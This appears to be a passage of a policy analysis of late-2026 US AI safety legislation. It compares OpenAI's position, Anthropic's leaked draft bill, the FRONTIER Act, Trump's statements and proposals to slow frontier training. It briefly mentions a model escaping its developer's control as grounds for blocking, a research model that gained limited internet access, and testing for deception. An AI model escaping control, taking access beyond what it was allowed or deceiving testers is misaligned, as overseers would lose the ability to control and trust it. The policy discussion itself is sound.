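*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 September the company asked for independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Five days later Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The June blueprint had already proposed outside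 audits and private assessors, but OpenAI's support for them in a bill was new.

Lehane endorsed the bill's independent assessments, but not the secretary's power to suspend a model. The bill also lacks the government test before release and the capability-based threshold that OpenAI wants. Still, OpenAI had opposed any official veto in June and was now partly supporting a bill that contained an emergency veto.

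### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been pitching to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, which Anthropic had listed as a separate risk in June, was not among the grounds.

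Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A federal judge rather than an agency would then decide whether to halt the model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

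| Question | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do private evaluators qualify? | The government authorises them | The under secretary licenses them | They register |
| Who can stop a model? | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | The commerce secretary, with review by a court | A federal judge |
| On what grounds? | Missing documents, a poor evaluation or a significant catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk from one of three causes |
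| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Federal law displaces some rules on disclosure and incident reports |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called its contents "sensible policies". The first claim is partly true, because a court's approval was one of the options in June. But in October the company put the weakest of its options on blocking into legislative language, and weakened it further by replacing "significant" risk with "imminent" risk and leaving out violations such as a missing evaluation.

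The change from licensing to registration also matters because an official who licenses evaluators can reject incompetent ones, while a register may do little more than record their names and addresses. Evaluator shopping would be most dangerous in a system like this, where companies pay the evaluators and no licence is required.

The draft also does not meet the condition Anthropic set in June for overriding state law, because it falls well short of the framework's strongest measures. It provides for registered evaluators but gives no agency the power to stop a model. BagheeraAltered reports that the preemption provision was already dividing Democrats in Congress.

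The power grid example from the comparison of the plans shows how much it could matter who decides whether to suspend a model. If a verifier found the danger on a Monday, the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the commerce secretary by Thursday, and the secretary could suspend the model before its release the following Monday. Under Anthropic's draft, officials might receive the warning on the same Thursday but would then need to prepare a case and persuade a judge over the weekend. Courts can move that fast in an emergency, but a judge with no technical staff, facing a developer's experts, might reasonably want longer.

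*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes stopping a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. Hashim also fears that passing it would use up the chance for stronger legislation. The point about existing law is a good one, because in June the government had restricted Anthropic's models in an evening without going to court. The FRONTIER Act would also take away some of that freedom, but it would give officials another fast way to act.

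Anthropic can fairly reply that the June order and its own continuing fight with the Pentagon are reasons to involve a judge. But the temporary emergency orders Anthropic suggested in June would give a developer much of the same protection without leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the leak Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That would answer only part of the criticism, because critics also objected to the requirement to go to court.

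### Trump's guardrails and the new Congress

Any of these bills would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In mid-September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton's appointment is consistent with the role that the June executive order gave the National Security Agency, and suggests that the administration took the security risks more seriously than Trump's remarks implied.

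In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are easier to reconcile if by guardrails he meant arrangements like the White House's unpublished testing framework, which officials can run without a new law. A statutory power to block models would be hard to square with them, though his own commerce secretary would control the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

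Federal agencies were also using their existing powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether the companies had violated consumer protection law. Such an investigation can uncover misleading safety claims, but it looks at past conduct and would be a slow way to stop a dangerous release.

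The November elections changed the outlook in Congress more than Trump's remarks did. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races, but campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Transformer thinks strong legislation is now much more likely.

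Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and votes, but they can't override a veto without support from many Republicans, so a bill with sponsors from both parties has an advantage. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Reintroducing it would let them fix the timing of preemption and the thresholds that can only rise. It would also reopen the argument over state laws, on which many Democrats will want to concede less than Republicans do.

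### From testing models to slowing their development

Over the summer the three men had discussed when a finished model could go on sale, and by the end of the year they were also discussing how fast companies should build the next one. In his September essay Amodei asked developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so the teams could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. This went well beyond the periodic reviews in his company's June framework, because people working inside a company could see an experiment go wrong before anyone wrote a report about it.

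Altman raised the issue internationally as well as in Congress. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. Stan reports that OpenAI also wanted Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. This gives Altman's July forum a more definite subject, but not yet a way to enforce its rules. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

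In July Hassabis had suggested a coordinated slowdown, so his support for Amodei's call in September was not a big change. But their plans had diverged, with Amodei asking for more government power and the body Hassabis had inspired going ahead without any.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects would continue.

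These steps required some sacrifice from Anthropic, but their effect on the wider race may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's pause does little when its rivals keep going and its own researchers continue with other work. That is the best argument for the legal requirement Amodei now wanted, which would let the government block training as well as release.

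In early December Axios reported calls for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave it about 15 weeks to use each model to work on its successor. A 90-day wait would leave about a month, and would give testers three months to look for deception or other dangerous behaviour. A delay that long would slow the process in which AI speeds up its own development, which a test before public release would hardly affect.

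A limit on research would also be much harder to enforce. A model's commercial release is public, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's researchers are using an unreleased model to write their code. Someone with Amodei's "employee-like access" might be able to, but a foreign developer could refuse that access and carry on. Sacks's complaint in August that China would not accept the same constraints is therefore a stronger objection to a limit on research than to a test for products sold in America.

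The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary some of the authority Amodei asked for by allowing emergency orders that suspend development or internal use. But the secretary would first have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. A routine wait between models would need a separate rule that applied before anyone had found a danger.
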